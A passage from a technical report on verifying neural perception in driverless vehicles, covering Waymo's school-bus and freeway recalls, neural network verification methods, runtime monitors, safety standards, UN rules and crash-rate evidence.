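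Waymo hasn't said whether it trained any network on the recordings, or whether the cars in the later violations had such a network, so we can't conclude that retraining on more data failed to fix the error. Four hours with buses in a car park may also leave out the passing traffic and blocked views that cause trouble on a street.

By mid-January the district's count had reached 24. One of the new cases was the 12 January incident, in which a remote worker wrongly answered "No" to a prompt from the car's software about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB investigators describe daylight, clear weather and a dry road, and say the bus had flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the worker replied.

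This differs from the fault in the recall report because the car moved off after a person gave a wrong answer. The detector may still have contributed. The software may have sent the question because the detector had low confidence, or because it always sends one in such situations. The worker may have had a poor view or made a mistake. Retraining the detector, improving the worker's video and requiring a second opinion before the car moves would each address a different possibility. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

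NHTSA had already asked Waymo for much of the evidence a diagnosis would need. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, required Waymo to describe the causes and failure mechanisms, how it detects stopped school buses, and the role of remote workers. For each incident, the agency wanted video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. With this material, an investigator could often tell whether the car had failed to detect the bus's signals or had detected them and driven on anyway.

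The agency also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody outside the company can check the claimed improvement. The district recorded 19 violations in about the first three months of the school year and five in the next two months, which included the winter holiday. The drop could be due to a partial fix or to fewer encounters with stopped buses.

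In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the update was an adequate remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes from the agency's filing that the total number of incidents is confidential. NHTSA found that most of them came after the update. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March, a statement that *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports. The finding and Waymo's statement can both be true if the later incidents clustered between November and March, or if some of them never led to a citation.

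The query will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal, and the public record doesn't establish the causes. The update may have failed to remove the original fault, or they may have had other causes, including a detector trained on too few examples of certain light patterns. Waymo left a similar question open in a 2026 recall over freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes that problem to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. Replaying the school-bus incidents could show which stage went wrong. To establish that missing data was the reason, Waymo would still have to retrain that stage with the missing examples and show that the new version waits for the bus.

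## Can mathematical guarantees cover the inputs that tests miss?

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, such as every speed at which a car must keep its doors locked. To prove something similar about a neural network, researchers must state mathematically which inputs the proof covers and which outputs are correct. Because perception has no written specification, most start by trying to prove only that tiny changes to an image do not change the network's output.

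### Local robustness

Take a test image *x* that a network *f* labels correctly. The network is locally robust at *x* for a distance ε if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all *i*,

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th number in the image. Every number may change by up to ε, in any combination.

Nobody can test all these images, so a program called a verifier works with ranges of values. Suppose a tiny network has one input *x*, which can vary from −0.1 to 0.1, and two neurons, *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*). The correct label's score exceeds the other label's by *m* = 0.15 − *h*₁ − *h*₂, so the network picks the correct label as long as *m* is positive.

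The simplest verifier bounds each neuron separately. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.1, so *m* is at least −0.05, which is too loose to rule out a change of label. This method ignores the fact that the two neurons can't both be large at once. A better verifier bounds each neuron by a straight line. Over this range, *h*₁ is at most (*x* + 0.1)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (0.1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x*, so *h*₁ + *h*₂ is at most 0.1 and *m* is at least 0.05. Because *m* stays positive, the label is the same for every *x* in the range.

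If the lines are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into positive *x*, where *h*₂ is zero, and negative *x*, where *h*₁ is zero, and bound each case separately. This is called branch and bound. Each split can double the number of cases, so the verifier may run out of time on a network with thousands of neurons.

The best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of the competition's problems:

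| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | The turn advice is acceptable throughout given ranges of the inputs |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million parameters | The label stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | The label stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
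| Simplified object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still identifies the object |
| General image classifier | 138 million parameters | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 input values change |

The main track had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Organisers and entrants chose many of the problems for their difficulty, so the number of counterexamples doesn't measure how often networks fail. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly Claude Opus 4.8.

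Verifiers can be wrong too. One of the top four tools gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, so a verifier's answer can be wrong in borderline cases. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check.

### How much of the input space a robustness proof covers

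One set of problems uses colour images of 32 × 32 pixels and lets each of the 3,072 colour values rise or fall by one brightness level out of 255. This allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different images, all of which would look the same to a person.

For the stop-arm detector, such a proof would cover a single camera frame of one bus, with slight noise. It probably wouldn't cover the next frame, because some pixel values can change by dozens of levels when the edge of the bus moves by one pixel. Verifying all 10,000 test pairs would cover 10,000 small neighbourhoods, which would include the low-mounted arm only if it was already in the test set. As with metamorphic testing, a network can also pass by giving consistent but wrong answers.

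Guarantees can cover wider neighbourhoods, but the networks that allow this are less accurate. The competition includes networks trained to be easy to verify on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For changes of up to 2 levels, one of these networks labelled 83.5% of the test photographs correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. For changes of up to 8 levels, another labelled 57.2% correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%. An ordinary network can label well over 90% of such photographs correctly.

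The collision-avoidance problems are different because the network has only five inputs, all physical quantities such as the other aircraft's distance. A proof over a range of distances therefore covers real situations that nobody tested. For a car, the difficulty is getting from statements about pixels to statements about distances.

### Proving that a vehicle stays safe

Closed-loop verification checks whether a vehicle controlled by a network can reach an unsafe state. It requires a model of how the vehicle moves, a set of starting states, and a way to calculate every state the vehicle could reach from them. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe over the period the calculation covers.

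The best-studied case is an aircraft taxiing along a runway, for which researchers have used several versions of a network called TaxiNet. From a camera on the wing, the network estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centre line and its heading error *θ*, the angle between its direction and that line. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, update the aircraft's state over a time step Δ*t* as follows:

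*p* ← *p* + *v*Δ*t* sin *θ*
*θ* ← *θ* + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan *φ*

The speed *v* is 5 metres a second, and the distance *L* between the front and back wheels is 5 metres. The controller sets the steering angle *φ* to −0.74 times the estimated distance minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error.

These equations are simple, but no such equation describes the camera, because nobody can write down every image it might deliver two metres to the right of the centre line, with all possible shadows and skid marks. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the generator, to produce runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers that vary the scene, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. When they connected the generator to TaxiNet, the combined network had four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for a verifier to handle.

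They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles over all the images the generator could draw. Suppose one cell covers positions 2.0 to 2.2 metres from the centre line and headings from 1° to 2°, and the steering angle is between −3° and −1°. According to the equations, after one second the aircraft will be between about 2.09 and 2.37 metres from the centre line, with a heading between −2° and 1°. The method treats every cell that overlaps this rectangle as reachable and repeats the calculation from there. Because it includes some states the aircraft can't reach, it may fail to prove that a safe cell is safe, but it never declares an unsafe cell safe.

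Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10° of straight ahead is close to the centre line after 16 seconds and stays there.

Both results assume that the generator could draw every camera image. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that earlier processing had reduced these images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in greyscale. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the generator is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so the proof may not cover even those images. They found that most training images were fairly close to the nearest image the generator could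 draw, but the proof doesn't account for this closeness. Proving robustness around every generated image could fill some of the gaps, but they leave this to future work.

### Emergency braking from camera images

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents the most advanced result of this kind for a car. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and a learned controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. The starting states, divided into 10,000 cells, cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres a second.

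They replaced the camera with a greyscale generator, then proved that the car always stops in time from 6,536 cells and found a collision from each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Most of the collisions are unavoidable because the modelled car can brake at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, and even full braking would be too late from about 32% of the starting states.

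However, this complete proof relies on an image generator that imitates the camera poorly. The greyscale generator scored 0.449 for similarity to new frames from the simulator, where 1 means identical images. Akinwande and colleagues built a better generator for colour images, which scored 0.823. With that generator, they had settled only about 82% of the cells after 550 hours on a graphics processor. They had also replaced the original distance network with one that is easier to verify. In ten hours of computation, their method verified 120 cells with the replacement and 10 with the original, although the original's average distance error was less than half the replacement's.

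Their colour generator does make the assumption easier to understand, because its extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting. The proof therefore covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of meaningless numbers. But they note that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it only on simulated frames.

Geometry can sometimes replace a learned generator. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the rules of perspective to calculate how a runway would appear to a landing aircraft's camera. This method suits a runway, which is a flat rectangle of known size, much better than a street full of people.

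### Replacing the camera with measured errors

Another option is to leave the images out of the model and describe only the network's mistakes. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test images and tabulated how often it gave each estimate for each true state. It then treated every estimate as a random draw from that table to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far. This works for a network of any size, but the result is a probability that depends on the test data.

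In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split such a table by lighting. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, the worst-case probability of an error within 40 time steps was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. The combined table gave 30.7%, which is about ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark.

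Mathematical guarantees can also bound the risk when the order of light and dark is unknown. If the starting conditions meet a certain requirement, the probability of an error after *k* blocks of 20 steps, in any order, is at most 1 − 0.694ᵏ. This bound reaches 97% after ten blocks, so it soon stops being useful.

Drawing each estimate separately also does not account for how errors tend to cluster. Clustered errors can make the aircraft drift much further than the calculation allows for.

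In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues instead allowed the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and calculated which ones the rest of the system could tolerate. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the centre line and pointing further right. The system can tolerate an estimate that places the aircraft near the centre if the heading is accurate, or one that gives a roughly straight heading if the position is accurate. If the network makes both mistakes at once, the aircraft may leave the taxiway. This gives engineers a precise requirement for a perception network that is more lenient than "always be correct", but Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the real network and camera meet it.

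### Simple rules around a learned planner

Engineers can also verify a simple backup controller instead of the learned planner. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally drives while a simple, verified controller stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the vehicle leaves the set of states from which that controller can keep it safe.

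In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) require an emergency brake to satisfy EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of safe states. This means that braking from any safe state leads only to safe states. If the switch to the emergency brake always acts in time, the vehicle is safe however badly the planner performs.

The switch needs a formula for when to act. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, provides one for following another car. The minimum safe gap is

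*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at *a* during that time and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes at *B*, the hardest braking the formula allows for. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

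Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29.4 metres. RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where other road users may be hidden.

The proof behind this formula is sound, but the car can apply it only to vehicles it has detected. The list of nearby objects usually comes from a learned component. If that component misses the vehicle ahead, the car doesn't calculate a gap. If it reports a stopped lorry as moving at 20 metres a second, the rule accepts a gap of 29.4 metres when the car needs 54.4. Rueß and Burton likewise point out that a missed or misclassified object could prevent emergency braking. Similarly, engineers can easily verify a rule that keeps the car stopped while a school bus has its arm out, but the rule has no effect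 if the detector reports "arm not out".

So these designs can remove the need to trust the planner, but perception must still be trusted. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) accept this in their design for driverless freight trains, described in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They confine learning to obstacle detection and use conventional software for everything else. Three detection modules, each with two channels, must agree, or the train falls back to a safe state. They calculate that dangerous failures would occur less than once in ten million hours at speeds of up to 120 km/h.

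The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose three detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle one time in a billion. If just 1% of the misses have a cause that affects all three detectors, such as fog, all three miss about one obstacle in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as many.

### Conformal prediction

Since perception will sometimes be wrong, engineers could give the safety rules a margin for error. In *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, Fränzle proposes combining statistical guarantees about learned components with the system's design and the laws of physics. Conformal prediction is one way to obtain such a guarantee, and it works with any network.

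Suppose engineers have 999 frames with known distances to the car ahead. They calculate the network's error on each frame, sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 950th, which is 1.8 metres. If the next frame comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, which would make it no more than 1.8 metres. In general, with *n* known errors and a permitted miss rate α, engineers use the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

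The car can then subtract 1.8 metres from each estimated distance. If the network estimates a gap of 31 metres, the true gap could be as small as 29.2 metres. That is less than the 29.4 metres in the example above, so the car should brake.

With a 5% miss rate, the true distance would still fall outside the range in many frames every hour. To guarantee at most one miss in a million, the engineers would need at least 999,999 estimates with known errors, so conformal prediction doesn't avoid the large samples that ordinary testing requires. The range also depends on having a distance estimate, and there is none for a car the system fails to detect.

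The guarantee requires the new frame and the known frames to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new city or a dirty lens breaks this condition. Acting on the guarantee can also break it, because a car that brakes earlier than the human drivers who made the recordings will encounter different scenes.

Even when the frames are exchangeable, the 95% is an average over all of them. Suppose 4% of frames are dark. If the range contains the true distance in 98% of bright frames and only 23% of dark ones, the overall rate is still 95%. Engineers can calibrate bright and dark frames separately, as Watson and colleagues separated their error tables, but they have to think of the condition first and collect enough examples of it.

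### Which assumptions can a monitor check?

All of these guarantees have the form "safe if the assumption holds". They are most useful when a monitor can check the assumption while the vehicle is moving.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Can a monitor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The label is the same throughout a neighbourhood | The camera image is within ε of a verified test image | Yes, by comparing pixels, but almost no road image will pass |
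| The aircraft stays on the runway | The generator could have drawn each image for the aircraft's true position | Only partly, because the aircraft doesn't have its true position |
| The car can stop behind the one ahead | The object list is complete and accurate | Other sensors can reveal some errors but can't prove there are none |
| The car can stop behind the one ahead | The road gives enough grip, and the front car brakes no harder than *B* | Wheel sensors can detect some loss of grip; nothing can check the front car's braking in advance |
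| The distance range is right 95% of the time | Road frames are exchangeable with the calibration frames | Only over many frames, and only if the true distances become known |

If a verifier were fast enough, a monitor could also run it on each live image. This would show that slight noise can't change the component's answer for that image, but the answer could still be wrong.

Păsăreanu and colleagues created a monitor that needs only the network's estimates. Their full requirement compares each estimate with the aircraft's true position, which may be unavailable, since the network is there to estimate it. The version without true positions is at least as strict. It guarantees safety without any assumption about the camera, because in their model the starting point and the steering commands determine where the aircraft is. The guarantee therefore depends on the model of the aircraft's movement,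 and a gust of wind could invalidate it. For both networks they tested, the probability of an alarm also approached 1 as the journey got longer, so the monitor would eventually interrupt the aircraft.

When a monitor can't determine whether an assumption holds, it can estimate the probability that it does. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) built one monitor for each assumption behind a proof and combined their outputs. If a proof needs two assumptions, and one has a 95% chance of holding and the other 90%, the chance that both hold is between 85% and 90%, depending on how the assumptions are related. In two case studies, the combined monitors successfully predicted safety violations, and their probabilities were more accurate than those of the separate monitors. But these probabilities are estimated from past data,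 so they can be wrong in conditions the data doesn't cover.

Some assumptions, such as "the stop arm is out", are hard to define formally. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines such conditions by example. Engineers choose reference images, and a pretrained network converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The condition counts as true if the current image's embedding is within a threshold distance of the nearest reference embedding.

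Engineers can then combine conditions with words such as "always" and "until", which have exact definitions in temporal logic. In one example from the paper, a robot's gripper must always stay empty. The distance threshold is 0.409, and the distances to the reference images in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth frame, when the robot grasps an object. Kapoor and colleagues use conformal prediction to help set the thresholds. Their monitors agreed closely with the true state of the scene in robot tasks, but they did not test the monitors on driving.

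For a school bus, the rule could be "once the arm is out, stay stopped until it is folded", with photographs to define "out" and "folded". Engineers could then formally state a requirement that they can't write in terms of pixels, but its meaning would depend on the pretrained network. If that network gives a low-mounted arm nearly the same embedding as a folded one, the monitor will treat the arm as folded and let the car proceed.

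## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

Standards bodies and regulators accept a written argument that the remaining risk is tolerable, with evidence that the company can find and correct its own mistakes. Engineers can't prove that a camera will deliver only the images their guarantees assume, and neither group requires them to.

### Four standards for one detector

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard that Salay and Czarnecki examined, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still prevent the accident. If a driverless car misses a school bus's stop arm, it could kill a child, and there is no driver to step in. Cars in cities also meet school buses fairly often. This hazard would probably get the second-highest of four ratings, and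 the rating determines how rigorous the development has to be.

ISO 26262 suits the computer that runs the detector. Engineers can estimate how often a memory fault will change one of the network's numbers, and they can add memory that corrects such errors. For the standard's highest level, the usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. But when the detector misses a low-mounted arm, the computer is running the network exactly as trained. One could call the miss a design fault, which the standard also covers, but its methods for preventing design faults start from a specification that perception lacks.

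ISO 21448 (2022) fills part of this gap. It covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, because the design can't cope with a situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Dry noon with the arm in plain view | Low sun, in which tests have shown that the detector misses arms |
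| Unknown | A new paint scheme that nobody tested but the detector handles | A low-mounted arm, before anyone has noticed the problem |

Developers have to show that known hazardous scenarios carry an acceptably low risk, and they have to search for unknown ones. Once a test driver reports the low-mounted arm, it becomes a known hazard, and after a successful repair it becomes a known safe scenario. Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain, so developers set a target for the remaining risk and support it with tests and road data. This again raises the question of whether the sample resembles the road.

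ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. Much of it concerns data. The stop-arm detector's makers would write requirements for their images, such as including every bus model in the two cities, check the images against those requirements, and explain why any remaining gaps are tolerable. They would also have to argue that the trained network meets its safety requirements, and to monitor it after release. The document sets no maximum error rate for a network.

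UL 4600, first published by the US standards organisation UL in 2020, covers the whole driverless vehicle and its operation. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case. Developers must address each item in its long lists of hazards and weak points, or explain why the item doesn't apply. The standard doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark. Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case is false. If one claim is that the detector misses fewer than one arm in 10,000 bus encounters, someone has to keep counting misses after the car goes on sale.

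### A safety case for the stop-arm detector

The top claim might be that, within its operational design domain, the car poses no unreasonable risk to children around stopped school buses. The makers would then break it down into claims that they can support separately:

| | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer runs the trained network correctly | Hardware analysis under ISO 26262 |
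| 2 | The detector was right on all 10,000 test frames | Test records and checked labels |
| 3 | **The detector will miss very few extended arms on the road** | Claim 2, plus reasons to believe that the test frames represent the road |
| 4 | The car stays stopped while the detector reports an arm | A verified rule and closed-loop tests |
| 5 | Monitors or remote workers catch enough of the remaining misses | Tests with deliberately induced errors |
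| 6 | The makers would notice a failure and restrict the cars in time | Fleet records and rehearsals |

Claim 3 extends the argument from tested to untested inputs. Claim 2 is a fact about stored images, but claim 3 also requires that the frames are a representative sample, that they contain enough independent encounters and that the cars run the version the makers tested. An assessor can confirm the version from a log but has to judge whether the sample is representative. A diligent assessor could decide that it is without anyone having thought of low-mounted arms.

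The makers could settle for a weaker claim 3 and rely more on claim 5. But they have tested the monitors on a finite set of errors too, so claim 5 contains a similar step.

Writing the argument down lets other people challenge it, but doesn't guarantee that they will. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. A developer whose cars have driven millions of miles without incident could easily make the same assumption.

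Outsiders can seldom check whether driverless cars satisfy their makers' safety arguments, because companies publish their methods more readily than their evidence. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo's Francesca Favarò and colleagues explain how the company organises its argument around hazards from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. Readers can judge whether that structure is sensible, but they would need the underlying test results to judge whether Waymo's cars satisfy the argument.

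### The UN rules of June 2026

The United Nations forum that voted on 24 June adopted two related texts. One is a Global Technical Regulation, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, which participating countries can bring into their own law. The other, which is not yet in force, is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, the UN Regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, a period that runs until the end of January 2027.

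According to *ADS* (2026), from the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the global text requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitor and report on the vehicles after release. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the management system must be audited and cover the driving system's whole life, and that each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for oversight.

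An audit of the management system examines the company more than the network. Auditors might ask who can halt a release, how a worker reports a near miss and whether anyone acts on the report. The answers are useful evidence because a company that handles such reports badly will probably overlook other problems. But a well-run company can still train a detector that misses low-mounted arms.

The testing rules require simulators and other test environments to meet criteria for credibility. A GlobalAutoRegs entry records a proposal, made two weeks before the vote, that manufacturers also document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Under that proposal, the stop-arm detector's makers would have to disclose, for instance, that their simulator renders rain but not drops on the lens, but they could not disclose limitations they are unaware of, such as the absence of a type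 of bus they don't know exists.

The automated system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Either an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case, depending on the country (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

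That leaves the assessor with a lot of discretion. Three weeks before the vote, Britain proposed guidance that manufacturers should explain how they apply the careful-driver standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists two approaches the proposal permits, comparing the system with a model of a reference driver and examining the system's behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with evidence that is hard to compare.

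Results from a fixed test would be easier to compare, but manufacturers could tune their networks to the published scenarios, and passing would then reveal little about how the networks handle other situations. The drafters had good reason to prefer an argument, though approval then depends on how hard the assessor questions the step from claim 2 to claim 3.

### Self-certification in the United States

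Under US federal law, manufacturers don't need government approval before selling a vehicle. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. No federal standard tests whether software can recognise a school bus's stop arm. NHTSA acts mainly after sale, when it collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and some, including California, require permits.

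The United States helped write the UN rules, and its representative said in January that it intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. Supporting the text does not by itself change American law, because countries that vote for a global regulation agree to put it through their own rule-making procedure, which may end without a new rule.

In a recall, owners usually take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns its fleet and can change the software remotely, so it may finish the repair before it files the recall. In November 2026 it recalled its software over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of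 the officer. Waymo completed the update on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November.

This arrangement lets a company deploy and repair quickly, but no federal official has to examine the safety argument before passengers get in. The public gets a description of a defect only after the company or the regulator finds it, and that description can be incomplete. Waymo left the field for the cause blank in both the school-bus recall and the June 2026 freeway recall.

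### Can the crash record stand in for proof?

Supporters of deployment can argue that nobody asks human drivers to prove anything about their visual systems, and that people care whether the car hurts anyone. If a fleet has far fewer injury crashes than humans driving in the same places, it is reasonable to let it continue even if nobody can say which images its detectors would get wrong. All the errors that matter, including those from strange interactions between components, eventually affect the crash rate. Supporters can also cite *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled several futures and found that allowing cars only slightly safer than human drivers generally saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

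The crash record is strong. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, which covers driving without a human at the wheel through January 2025. The crashes come from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, the mileage from Waymo, and the human rates from crash databases for the same areas and types of road and vehicle.

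Waymo's overall rate was significantly lower than the human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent than in the benchmark.

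Waymo employees wrote the study, but the crash reports are public and others can check the method. Waymo has since made larger claims, including a figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so the study raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the figure for intersections would fall only from 96% to about 94%. In 2024 Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used a different benchmark, liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, they found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

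Both benchmarks include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating them is easier than matching the careful driver in the UN rules. In a stricter comparison by Waymo, John Scanlon and colleagues (2022) simulated reconstructed fatal crashes with a model of an unimpaired human who is always looking at the danger. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This supports the company's position, but the result depends on simulations of a small set of reconstructed crashes.

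Deaths are still too rare to show whether the fleet is better than human drivers at avoiding them. At the average US rate, human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths over 200 million miles, and by chance would cause one or none about 36% of the time. A low count for the fleet is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. Serious-injury crashes are a sensible substitute if they fall in step with fatal ones, which may not hold for a machine that makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.

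**New software.** The 56.7 million miles cover many releases, but not the one on the road today. The record is reasonable evidence that the company's process usually produces safe releases, but weaker evidence that any particular release is safe. The school-bus fault, for example, arrived in an ordinary update.

Crash counts are also slow to reveal a bad update. Suppose a fleet has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles and drives 3 million miles a week. It would average about 7 such crashes in four weeks, or about 14 if an update doubled the rate. If the company raises an alarm at 13 crashes, it has a 3% chance of a false alarm but would still miss the doubling about one time in three.

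The study compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the places where Waymo drove, mainly Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, so it doesn't show how the cars would do in a city with snow. It also covers only surface streets, because Waymo did not yet carry the public on freeways without a driver. The freeway service was a new kind of driving, though Waymo used the same process and had an excellent record elsewhere.

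### What fleet monitoring found on the freeways

The recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA and amended on 2 July 2026 gives the clearest public account of the events. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures.

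On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and the company reported the recall to NHTSA on 12 June. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

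The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes a statement in which Waymo stressed that it had restricted freeway driving and told regulators on its own initiative.

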